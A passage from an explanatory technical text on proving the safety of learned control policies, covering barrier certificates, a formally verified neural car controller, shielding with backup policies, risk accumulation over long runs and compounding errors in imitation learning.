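*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) compares both ways of handling time for obstacles that move according to a known rule. One adds the obstacles' positions to the state, so that the definition of a collision no longer depends on time, and the other uses a different certificate for each step. Either way, the certificates bound the probability of a collision over a fixed number of steps.

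For a robot with two coordinates among three obstacles with two coordinates each, the enlarged model has eight state variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 495 terms in eight variables but only 15 in two. Fifty separate two-variable certificates, one per time step, would have up to 750 terms in total, which is more than the single large certificate. But Mazouz and colleagues consider solving for one certificate in many dimensions often intractable, and their time-indexed certificates gave tighter bounds. These certificates cover only a fixed horizon, because each further step requires another one.

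### A neural controller in motorway traffic

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, dealt with several of these problems at once. Their network controls a car following another car, and chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate at irregular intervals of up to T seconds. The following car's braking strength varies but never falls below a known minimum, and the car in front may brake or accelerate at any time.

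Their invariant requires that the two cars would stop without touching if both braked now, ours at its guaranteed minimum and the one in front at its maximum. Suppose both are travelling at 30 metres per second. If our brakes guarantee a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and the front car's can reach 5, our car needs 112.5 metres to stop and the front car needs 90. The gap must then exceed 22.5 metres plus the length of a car.

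The network may hold its speed only if the gap will still be large enough at its next decision. If that decision could be a second away, the car may travel another 30 metres first, so the required gap rises to 52.5 metres plus a car's length. This extra distance, speed times reaction time, corresponds to the term jv in the invariant for brake failures. The proof also includes a clock that records when the network last made a decision. Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that the invariant holds for trips of any length.

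The remaining question was whether the network's next action is permitted in every state of the invariant. It was not, and after 3.6 hours the verifier had found nearly 15,000 regions where the network could choose a forbidden action. Simulations started in those regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic, all of which braking could have prevented, and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. In a separate test, the researchers sampled 1,000 starts inside the invariant, made the car in front brake hard and gave the network's car its weakest brakes. The network's car crashed in 996 of them. The car in front had rarely braked hard in training.

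A second network, trained with frequent emergency braking by other cars, had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. The verifier still found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions, and simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. These figures are not crash rates, because the researchers deliberately started the simulations where the network was wrong, but they show that 1,000 successful runs can miss many situations in which the network crashes.

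In 221 of the simulated cases, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. The simulator caused these crashes by approximating continuous motion with coarse time steps. With finer steps, they disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

### When small errors grow exponentially

Step-by-step verification fails for some systems even though they follow a fixed rule, because tiny differences between two states grow exponentially. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this growth. After t steps, a small error is about e^(λt) times as large. If λ is positive, the system is usually chaotic. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives 1/λ as the time beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless.

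When the error doubles at every step, more precision extends the horizon only slightly. An error that starts at a thousandth of what the verifier can tolerate reaches the limit after about 10 steps. One that starts at a millionth takes about 20, so a thousandfold improvement adds only about 10 steps. When the verifier's bounds on the braking car were loose, the error in the distance grew only with the square of the number of steps, so the same improvement would multiply the horizon by about 32.

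Learned policies can produce either kind of behaviour. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of several standard training methods produced policies with negative exponents, so small disturbances died out. In simulated walking and running tasks, every method produced chaotic motion. The paper concludes that such policies are not robust. As a claim about safety, this is too strong, because two runs of a walking robot can diverge completely while the robot stays upright in both.

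An invariant can prove safety without predicting where the system will be. For example, the rule x′ = 4x(1 − x) is chaotic for x between 0 and 1, and its errors double at each step on average. Boxes propagated forwards from a narrow range of starting points would soon cover most of the interval and give no useful prediction. But a line of algebra shows that 4x(1 − x) lies between 0 and 1 whenever x does, so x never leaves this range.

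Nobody has such a simple description of the states from which a walking robot will stay upright. According to *ContractionPPO* (2026), certified control of legged robots with many joints is still difficult, and policies that learned to trot and run have no formal guarantees. The paper proposes building a robustness certificate into training, using contraction, the property that nearby runs converge. This aims to reduce the sensitivity itself instead of computing more precisely.

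### Hidden state

A verifier may also have to reason about a variable that the policy can't observe. Suppose the braking car has a sensor for distance but not for speed. A reading of 16 could come from a car at speed 5, which will stop in time, or from one at speed 6, which won't. If the brakes always work, two readings are enough to determine the speed. For example, if the previous reading was 22, the car has just moved 6 units, and braking has reduced its speed to 5.

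If the brakes may have failed on that step, the speed could be 5 or 6, and the two readings aren't enough to tell which. We then need a belief, the set of all states that fit the observations so far. To show that the car is safe, we must show that the invariant holds for every state in the belief, and here it fails for speed 6. The next reading will be 11 or 10 and will reveal the speed, but if the reading is 10, no action can save the car.

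A proof may refer to a variable that the policy can't observe, as long as it covers every value the variable could have. For recurrent policies, this includes memory contents that no real run would produce, which Marzari and colleagues point out a verifier usually can't identify. Even if it could, computing the exact set of unsafe memory contents would be intractable.

### Can a richer state make every system regular?

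Irregularity is a fault of the model, in the sense that adding variables to the state can restore a fixed rule. A counter, a clock, a history or the positions of the obstacles did this in the examples above, and in principle we could include the entire past. This is why induction has no special difficulty with irregular systems. But a system with a fixed rule can still be unsafe. The model with unlimited brake failures has a clear rule, and every moving car in it can crash. The proof also needs limits on failures, delays and wear, which adding variables doesn't supply.

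Adding information to the state also increases the number of possible states. With distances from 1 to 500 and speeds from 0 to 30, the braking car has 15,500 safe states. The failure counter doubles this to 31,000, and the clock for the brake tests raises it to 310,000. Beliefs increase the number far more, because 31 possible speeds form about two billion sets. If the state contains the entire past, it grows at every step and never repeats, so a proof needs a summary of the past that stays small.

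The more serious problem is that engineers cannot tell from a proof whether its model is missing a variable. The proof without brake failures is valid for its model, and nothing in it indicates that real brakes can fail. A failed search for a controller can be a hint. Akbarzadeh and colleagues note that the search will often fail if the true disturbances exceed the assumed limit, but it may also return a controller, which then has no guarantee. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with recorded runs, though this reveals a rare event only if it happens during recording.

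When Prebet and colleagues examined their motorway simulator by hand, they found that its specification left out a variable. According to the specification, the "brake" action slows the car. In the simulator's default setting, the action instead lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller moved the car towards that target. If a car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, the "brake" action would lower the target to 15, and the car would speed up. A model without the target speed can't represent this, so a proof that relies on braking would not apply to the simulated car. The researchers trained a new network whose actions control the acceleration directly.

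## Can short checks during operation keep an unverified policy safe?

The proofs so far are completed before deployment, so they have to cover every state the policy might reach. A controller can instead check each action just before taking it. It then has to consider only the current state, and a quick simulation may be enough. If the simulation can't confirm that the action is safe, a simpler backup policy acts in place of the network. This approach is called shielding. Bastani (2019) proposed a version that requires no proof about the network in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*.

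### One step forward and a way back

Model predictive shielding needs a backup policy and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the backup never leaves. For the braking car, the backup is to brake, and the invariant set contains every state in which the car has stopped before the wall. A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the system from there into the invariant set within N steps, without passing through an unsafe state. Before each action, the shield does the following:

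1. It computes the state that the network's action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup from that state for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation safely reaches the invariant set, it allows the network's action. Otherwise it applies the backup's action.

Until now, a verifier had proved that the car's network always brakes. Suppose instead that the network may either brake or hold its speed, and that nobody has verified it. The car is at distance 240 with speed 20, and the network wants to hold its speed at every step. Stopping from speed 20 takes 210 units, so the shield allows the car to hold only if more than 210 units will remain afterwards:

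| Step | Speed | Distance | Distance after holding | Must exceed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 240 | 220 | 210 | hold |
| 1 | 20 | 220 | 200 | 210 | brake |
| 2 | 19 | 200 | 181 | 190 | brake |
| … | … | … | … | … | brake |
| 11 | 10 | 65 | 55 | 55 | brake |
| 12 | 9 | 55 | 46 | 45 | hold |
| 13 | 9 | 46 | 37 | 45 | brake |

Once the shield has intervened, it doesn't have to stop the car. At step 12 it allows the network's action again, because holding speed uses up less distance when the car is slow. From step 13 the car brakes until it stops, 1 unit from the wall.

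We can prove by induction over time that the car's state is recoverable at every step. The base case is that the car starts in a recoverable state. For the inductive step, suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield allows the network's action, it has just checked by simulation that the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes the car one step along a safe path of at most N steps into the invariant set, or keeps the car in that set if it is already there. Either way, the next state is recoverable. Recoverable states are safe, so the car never crashes.

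This proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses its actions, so it holds even for a network that picks them at random. The recoverable states form an inductive invariant of the car with its shield, but nobody has to find a formula for them, because the shield only has to check whether one particular state is recoverable. Zhu and colleagues' verified programs can also serve as backups, but their tool had to compute invariants in advance.

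### Why a longer check is not a safer one

The guarantee comes from the invariant set at the end of the simulation. Suppose a shield lacked this set and required only that the car not crash during the next 19 steps of braking. A car at distance 230 and speed 20 could stop in time if it braked immediately, but this shield would let it hold its speed and move to distance 210. After 19 steps of braking from there, the car is 1 unit from the wall and still moving. It therefore passes the check but crashes on the next step, like the car that passed the 27-step check. A 20-step check would have prevented this crash, but only because a car braking from speed 20 always stops within 20 steps.

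With the invariant set in place, even a very short check is safe. If the shield simulates only 5 steps of braking, it never allows a speed above 5, because a faster car can't stop within those steps. The car would also have to start at speed 5 or less. This shield is very restrictive, but the proof still holds. With the car's larger invariant, in which the distance exceeds the braking distance, the shield needs no simulation at all. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, likewise notes that the choice of N affects only the computing time and how often the shield intervenes, not the safety proof.

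In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) tested SPICE, a shield that protects a policy during training without using an invariant set. SPICE learns a model of the environment from data and approximates that model near the current state with linear equations and an error bound. It uses this approximation to work out which sequences of actions would keep the system safe for the next H steps, and chooses the sequence whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposed.

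The experiments covered ten simulated tasks and several values of H, the number of steps the system looks ahead. Looking one step ahead usually gave poor safety, because the system could easily end up in a state with no safe actions left. In one obstacle-avoidance task, violations fell as H grew, but in several other tasks, including cruise control, a very long look-ahead led to more violations. Looking five steps ahead worked well for most tasks.

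Anderson and colleagues explain that the model's errors accumulate with each step of look-ahead. In one of their examples, a car has a speed limit of 1 and a current speed of 0.9, and each step may change its speed by up to 0.01 more or less than predicted, so a plan for H steps must leave a margin of 0.01H. If this car had no brakes, then at H = 11 even a plan with no acceleration would fail, because the speed could reach 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01. The shield would have no permitted plan left, even though the errors would rarely all increase the speed. When that happens, SPICE falls back on a simple controller that isn't always safe.

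The safety theorem for SPICE assumes that a permitted plan exists at every step. If each plan ended in an invariant set and the model were accurate, the assumption would hold by induction, since the rest of the old plan would still be available. SPICE starts without a model, so its designers could not compute such a set. The study doesn't show that long look-ahead is harmful when the model is good.

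SPICE had 73% fewer violations on average than another shield that uses a neural network to predict long-term safety. SPICE had more violations on three of the ten tasks, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that its short look-ahead may be one reason.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

A stopped car stays where it is, but a pole balanced on a cart falls at the slightest disturbance, so a motionless, upright pole is useless in practice as an invariant set. Bastani enlarged the set with a linear controller, which moves the cart according to how far the pole leans and how fast it is falling. He used polynomial optimisation to compute a region around the upright position that the cart and pole never leave under this controller.

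A second neural network, the recovery policy, is meant to bring the pole back to that region from further away. This policy needs no proof, because the shield simulates what it would do from the state being checked. If the recovery policy is bad, the shield intervenes more often, but the guarantee still holds. *RECREG* (2026), a more recent shielding method, similarly requires only that the backup be "good enough" from the initial states.

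In Bastani's experiment, the cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. He trained both networks on 200-step runs and let the shield look up to 100 steps ahead. Without the shield, the main network was perfectly safe over 200 steps, but its measured safety fell to almost zero over 1,000 steps. The shielded version stayed at 100%. Bastani defines this measure as the share of visited states that are safe, but the figure probably counts whole runs, because the share couldn't have fallen below 20% if the first 200 steps were still safe. Either way, the main network's safety over 200 steps was a poor predictor of its safety over the next 800.

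The shielded cart didn't travel as far as the unshielded one in the 200-step test. Without the recovery policy, the shielded cart hardly moved, because the shield never let it leave the region around the upright position. The formal guarantee is also incomplete, because Bastani computed that region using polynomials in place of the cart's equations of motion. He acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover the difference, although he considers it very small.

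Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Their shield doesn't choose between two actions. It changes the network's action as little as necessary to keep recovery possible. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that reached a height of 3.5 metres, but it was not allowed above 3 metres. The researchers trained ten networks with each method and tested each network on 1,000 runs:

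| Method | Safe runs | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Their shield, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Their shield, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| No shield, high penalty for violations in training | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| No shield, low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

The learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, so the main network had more freedom to act. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor, or 0.82 milliseconds when the researchers added two walls.

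This guarantee has no time limit, unlike Wu and colleagues' proofs for drones. But it assumes a known model with no random disturbances, and it applies only to the network and shield together. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield from the trained network, the share of safe runs fell to 0%.

### When the model is wrong

A shield is reliable only if its simulations are accurate. If the brakes fail at step 1 of the shielded car's run, the car can no longer stop in time, and the next check will detect this too late to help.

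To fix this, the shield can simulate the worst case the designers consider possible. If the brakes may fail once, a car at speed 20 needs more than 230 units of distance, according to the invariant with a failure counter. The shield would then prevent the car from holding its speed even at distance 240, because doing so would leave only 220 units.

Unlike a prediction of the whole run made in advance, each shielding check starts from a new measurement of the state, so prediction errors can accumulate only over the N steps of one simulation. A model that is accurate for 30 steps can therefore be enough for a run of a million steps. The measurements must also be accurate, which Bastani assumes.

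Later versions allow for uncertainty. One estimates the chance of recovery by sampling possible outcomes, according to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025). Goodall objects that its heuristics break the guarantee. His own method uses a learned model to predict a range of outcomes for each action, and allows the action only if recovery is likely enough. The designers must still supply a backup and its invariant set, and the guarantee is now probabilistic.

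A simulation can also miss what happens between its time steps. A car that moves 20 units per step could pass through a barrier 10 units thick without being inside it at any checked moment. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (2025), which uses a similar shield inside a motion planner, explicitly assumes that the path between two consecutive safe states is safe.

Yun and colleagues also tested model predictive shielding on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane, with 20 control updates per second. The vehicle broke the safety limits in 2.2% of runs and left the lane by up to 0.67 metres. Bastani's theorem rules out such violations when the step-by-step model is exact, so the test must have failed to meet at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

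### States with no way back

If the shield starts in a state from which the backup can't recover, the induction has no base case. A different backup might still work. For example, a car that is too close to the wall to brake might be able to swerve. In other cases, no policy could prevent a crash.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows how to distinguish these cases when the model has finitely many states. The algorithm starts with a candidate policy, follows all its possible outcomes and replaces actions that lead to failure. If it finds a policy whose outcomes never include a failure, that policy is safe forever, even if its outcomes loop back to earlier states. If it runs out of alternatives at the starting state, no safe policy exists.

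The algorithm decided almost all the test problems within a second, including some with up to 80 integer variables. In the worst case, its running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Schmalz and Jain developed the method to test learned policies, not to shield them, but designers could use it to check whether a better backup exists.

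### Time and lost performance

The time needed for each check grows in proportion to N. If a check takes too long, Bastani's shield can stop it and use the backup. This preserves the guarantee because the backup is always safe from a recoverable state. On a slow computer, the shield therefore uses the backup more often, but it remains safe as long as the computer can still compute the backup's action in time.

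Model predictive shielding can be so cautious that it prevents a system from completing its task. Suppose a car is approaching a railway crossing and its backup is to brake. If braking after the next step would leave the car on the tracks, the shield makes it brake now, even if it could safely drive across and stop on the other side.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares this shield with gatekeeper, a method that also checks plans that switch to the backup later. Once such a plan has passed, the rest of it remains valid at the next step, so the induction still works.

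In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, a robot had to cross a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, repeatedly swept through. Its backup plan was to hide in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once, then reached its goal. The original controller was in charge 87.5% of the time with gatekeeper, compared with 55.3% with model predictive shielding. Checking gatekeeper's possible switching times in parallel took 1.30 milliseconds per decision, about the same as model predictive shielding. These figures are averages over only five trials. Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper loses most of its advantage if it doesn't look far enough ahead.

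Training with the shield on also reduces the loss in performance. When Yun and colleagues added their shield to the quadrotor only after training, every run was still safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the network had trained with the shield.

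## What remains when each step is only probably safe?

Goodall's shield allows an action if the system is likely enough to recover afterwards. Suppose "likely enough" means 99.99%, so that each step may fail with probability ε = 0.0001. Induction over time still works, but it now multiplies probabilities. If a run survives n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the next step fails with probability at most ε whatever has happened so far, then the run survives n + 1 steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. The risk over T steps is therefore at most

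1 − (1 − ε)^T

and it equals this if every step has exactly the same risk. For ε = 0.0001:

| Steps | Risk of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 36,000 (an hour at ten decisions a second) | 97% |

To keep the risk over that hour below 1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in 3.6 million. No constant risk is small enough for unlimited time, because (1 − ε)^T tends to 0 for every positive ε. A long-run guarantee requires the risk per step to shrink. For example, if it starts at 0.0001 and halves at every step, the total risk never exceeds 0.0002.

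A failure rate measured over short runs doesn't show whether the risk is constant. Suppose 1% of cars crash within 100 steps. If every car has a 0.01% chance of crashing at each step, 63% will crash within 10,000 steps. If instead 1% of the cars have a defect that shows up early and the rest are fine, the share that crash will stay at 1%.

### What failure-free tests support

Suppose a policy completes N independent test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate per episode is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/N an upper bound on p at 95% confidence.

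A thousand episodes without a failure support a failure rate below 0.3%, and 30,000 support a rate below 0.01%. A single failure in N episodes raises the upper bound from about 3/N to about 4.7/N.

Short episodes don't reduce the total amount of testing. Suppose we want to show that the risk of failure in a 10,000-step run is at most 1%. We could test 300 full runs, or 30,000 episodes of 100 steps each. The episodes would bound the risk per episode at 0.01%, and adding up the risks of the 100 episodes in a full run gives 1%. Both plans take 3 million steps and give the same bound. The short episodes are easier to run in parallel, but we have to assume that every part of a long run is like a test episode.

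### Joining short episodes into a long run

The braking car shows what happens when this assumption is false. Suppose we test it for 27 steps at a time, each time from distance 460 and speed 30. It passes all 1,000 tests, so the risk per episode is below 0.3%, and joining two episodes would suggest a risk below 0.6% over 54 steps. In fact the car always crashes on step 28. The tests miss this because each one ends at distance 1 and speed 3, and none starts from that state.

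A guarantee over many episodes needs an inductive step showing that, from any state in a set S, an episode is safe and ends in S again with probability at least 1 − δ. The risk over n episodes is then at most nδ. More tests from the same start wouldn't establish this step. Tests from randomly chosen starts wouldn't either, because they bound only the average risk over S, and the next episode may begin in one of the riskiest states.

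We can still use the risk in short tests to bound the risk over a long run of episodes if we know how much their starting states differ from those in the tests. If no starting state is more than K times as likely in the long run as in the tests, the risk per episode is at most K times the risk in testing. Suppose a car starts on ice in 1 of every 1,000 tests but in 1 of every 10 episodes when deployed. Then K is at least 100, and a tested risk of 0.01% could become 1%. If the long run reaches starting states that the tests never included, no finite K exists.

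Prebet and colleagues' second network, for example, had no failures in 1,000 runs. That result bounds its failure rate at 0.3% only for starts chosen the same way as in those runs, not for starts in the regions the verifier had flagged.

### Compounding errors in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Its designers usually measure its error on the states the expert visited. But once deployed, the policy visits states that result from its own actions, so it operates in different conditions from those it was tested in.

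Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learned policy's extra loss over the expert it imitates can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the policy differs from the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and each step's loss is between 0 and 1. The policy stays on the expert's path until its first mistake, so the probability of any mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may do badly in every remaining step, which adds a loss of at most T. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

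Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth really is quadratic at first. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but at run time it receives its own last prediction, so one slip makes the following predictions wrong too, until another slip happens to cancel it. With ε = 0.0001, their formula gives these numbers:

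| Steps | Expected mistakes if errors didn't carry over | Expected mistakes in the example | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 47 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2,839 | 10,000 |

The quadratic bound applies to total cost, and the risk of a crash grows more slowly. If the expert never crashes, the policy can crash only after a mistake, so the probability of a crash within T steps is at most Tε. But ε is an average over the states the expert visits up to step T, so bounding the risk of a T-step run requires demonstrations that are also T steps long.

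Ross and colleagues also gave a bound of uTε, where ε is now the error on the states the policy itself visits and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. In lane-keeping, an expert can usually steer back within a few steps, so u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. For the braking car at distance 466 and speed 30, a single step without braking makes a crash unavoidable, even for an expert. In the worst case, u is about as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

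Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, reduces the policy's error on the states it reaches itself. It trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, runs that policy, and asks the expert what it would have done in the states the policy reached. It adds these answers to the training data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In theory, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to the horizon. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. It requires an expert that can keep answering questions about new states, and an imperfect policy has to run to reach those states.

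### When the horizon stops mattering, and when it matters far more

Later work has shown that the quadratic growth is avoidable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra for discrete actions, such as moves in chess or words in a sentence. If training minimises the log loss, which penalises the policy for giving a low probability to the expert's actions, a longer horizon may not harm performance. The analysis compares the policy's distribution over whole runs with the expert's, so it doesn't multiply a per-step error by the number of steps. The data must still contain whole runs, so the result doesn't justify inferring how a policy behaves in long runs from short demonstrations.

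The result depends on the policy matching the expert's action exactly, which almost never happens when actions are real numbers. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner with n samples can get within about 1/n of the correct action on average but has zero probability of matching it exactly, so a bound based on exact matches is useless.

They then proved that errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems. In their problems, the physics is exponentially stable with or without the expert in control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learning algorithm is given only demonstrations, not the physics. If it returns a policy of similarly simple form, there is always a problem on which the error in operation is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the achievable training error,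 where H is the horizon. That factor is about 132 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The growth stops at a limit that depends on how smooth the policy is.

The proof relies partly on the fact that a rule which stabilises one system can destabilise another. Suppose a car's sideways position x, measured from the centre, halves at each step without steering, and steering adds u to it. An expert who steers by u = −1.2x turns x into −0.7x, so the car approaches the centre. In a second car, steering subtracts u instead, and its expert steers by u = 1.2x, which also gives −0.7x. But if the first expert's rule controls the second car, x becomes 1.7x at each step, and an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 14 steps.

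In this example, a learner could tell the cars apart by watching any demonstration that starts off-centre. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of systems that the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell apart. Taking no action would be safe in either system but would imitate the expert badly, and any simple policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two. In their simulation of such a system, policies that took random actions or none at all had larger errors at first but ended with smaller ones than every learned policy.

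This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every robot trained by imitation will behave this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also found several ways around it:

- If the demonstrations cover a sufficiently wide spread of states, ordinary imitation works with limited compounding, provided that the expert stabilises the system.
- If the policy commits to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, the proof no longer applies. In the simulation, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error.
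- If the physics is known, the designers can consider only policies that keep the closed loop stable. The error in operation is then at most a fixed multiple of the errors on the expert's states, added up over the run.

If the physics may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes these lower bounds as evidence that changing the learning procedure isn't enough, and studies changes to the data and to how the policy acts.

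### Bounding the risk over unlimited time

A barrier certificate for a deterministic system is a function B that never rises. When the next state is partly random, that is often too much to ask, and a supermartingale certificate requires only that B doesn't rise on average. Oumer, Murali and Zamani, in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, state the usual conditions, for some number γ between 0 and 1:

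- B is never negative
- B is at most γ in every permitted starting state
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is at most its current value

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most γ, however long the system runs. B behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or unfavorable to her. She starts with 1 cent and stops if she reaches a dollar. Her expected money never exceeds 1 cent, so her chance of reaching the dollar is at most 1%, no matter how many rounds she plays.

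The braking car has a certificate of this kind. Suppose its brakes fail with probability 0.001 on each step, independently, and it starts at distance 500 and speed 30. As we saw, no distance is enough if the brakes may fail any number of times, but this one is enough for any single failure. Let f be the number of failures so far while the car was moving, and let

B = (f + v/999)/2

A crash requires at least two failures, so B is at least 1 in any crash. On each step of a moving car, B falls by 1/1998 with probability 0.999 and rises by 1/2 with probability 0.001. The average fall and the average rise are both 0.0005 per step, so they cancel. B starts at 30/1998, so the probability that the car ever crashes is at most 1.5%.

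That bound is very loose because the certificate uses only averages. The probability of two or more failures before the car stops is about 0.05%, and not every pair of failures causes a crash.

It covers unlimited time because the car eventually stops and is then in no danger. If the car made a new trip every day, each trip would carry its own risk, and after 100 trips the bound would be 78%. No choice of B can avoid this. If a system runs forever and its risk at every step is at least some fixed ε, it will almost certainly fail eventually, so no valid certificate for it can have γ below 1.

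### What a proof for unlimited time assumes

Taken literally, this rules out many systems with ordinary noise. Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which gives disturbances of any size some probability, however tiny. In one of Oumer and colleagues' examples, each step halves x and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The system starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe region is between 1.6 and 1.9. Once x is near 0, reaching 1.6 in a single step would take noise of 32 standard deviations. The probability of this is less than one in 10²⁰⁰ per step, but it stays roughly constant, so over unlimited time x would eventually enter the unsafe region.

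Oumer and colleagues make the usual assumption that the process stops if it is about to leave the modelled region, here 0 to 3. Near 0, the noise soon pushes x below 0, so in the model the process stops there. The unlimited-time guarantee doesn't cover what the system does outside the region, so somebody has to check separately whether leaving it is safe.

The same example shows how loose a certificate can be. The first step takes x to about 1.15 at most, so it jumps over the unsafe region, and landing there would take noise of at least nine standard deviations. The true probability of safety is practically 1 for any realistic running time. The certificates proved much less:

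| Method | Functions | Degree | Proved probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate | 1 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Ordinary certificate | 1 | 6 | 10.8% |
| Ordinary certificate | 1 | 10 | 38.9% |
| Several functions | 2 | 3 | 14.1% |
| Several functions | 3 | 3 | 27% |
| Several functions, k = 2 | 3 | 3 | 39.5% |
| Several functions, k = 3 | 4 | 3 | 49.5% |

The starting region is only 0.1 away from the unsafe one, so B has to drop from 1 to a small value within that distance, which a low-degree polynomial can't do well. The methods in the last four rows use a different function for each of the first few steps. The expected value of each function after one step must be at most a fixed multiple of the previous function's current value, and only the last function has to meet a long-run condition.

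### Letting the expected value rise

Suppose B may rise by up to c per step on average. Add to B an allowance of c for every step that remains before a fixed horizon T. The sum starts at B₀ + cT, where B₀ is the starting value of B, and it doesn't rise on average. The gambler's argument then bounds the risk over T steps by

(B₀ + cT)/λ

where λ is the lowest value of B in any unsafe state. With B₀ = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the bound is 2% at 100 steps and 11% at 1,000. At 10,000 steps it is 101%, which is no bound at all. A small average rise has much the same effect as a small constant risk.

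k-induction can restore the guarantee for unlimited time. B may still rise by c per step on average, but after every k steps its expected value must be no higher than before. Steps 0, k, 2k and so on then form one chain along which B doesn't rise on average. Steps 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on form another, and there are k chains in total, as in the example of a delayed reaction. The chain that begins at step i starts with an expected value of at most B₀ + ic, and the gambler's argument applies to each. With λ = 1, adding up the k bounds gives a total risk of at most

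kB₀ + k(k − 1)c/2

For the same values of B₀ and c:

| k | Bound on the risk over unlimited time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.01% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 50 | 62% |

Each chain needs its own starting value, just as it needed its own base case in the deterministic proof. Extra base cases only added computing time there, but here they also weaken the conclusion, because their risks add up.

Oumer and colleagues avoid the limit on each rise by using a separate function for each of the k chains and bounding its expected value at the chain's first step. They also combine k-induction with the sequences of functions in the last two rows of the earlier table. For a predator–prey model with two variables, they found no ordinary certificate up to degree 8 and no k-inductive one up to degree 6 with k ≤ 3, but they proved a safety probability of 85.6% in 14 seconds using two functions of degree 5. For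 a system with four variables, they proved 99.97% in about three and a half minutes using three functions of degree 6. Adding k-induction with k = 2 gave the same probability with degree 5, but took 29 minutes. None of these systems has a neural policy, and the method requires polynomial dynamics.

### Value functions as certificates

Training a learned policy may already produce something close to a certificate. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate a value function V, the total reward a policy can expect from each state, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. (This γ is unrelated to the risk bound above.) *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, a constant minus V meets the conditions of a supermartingale certificate.

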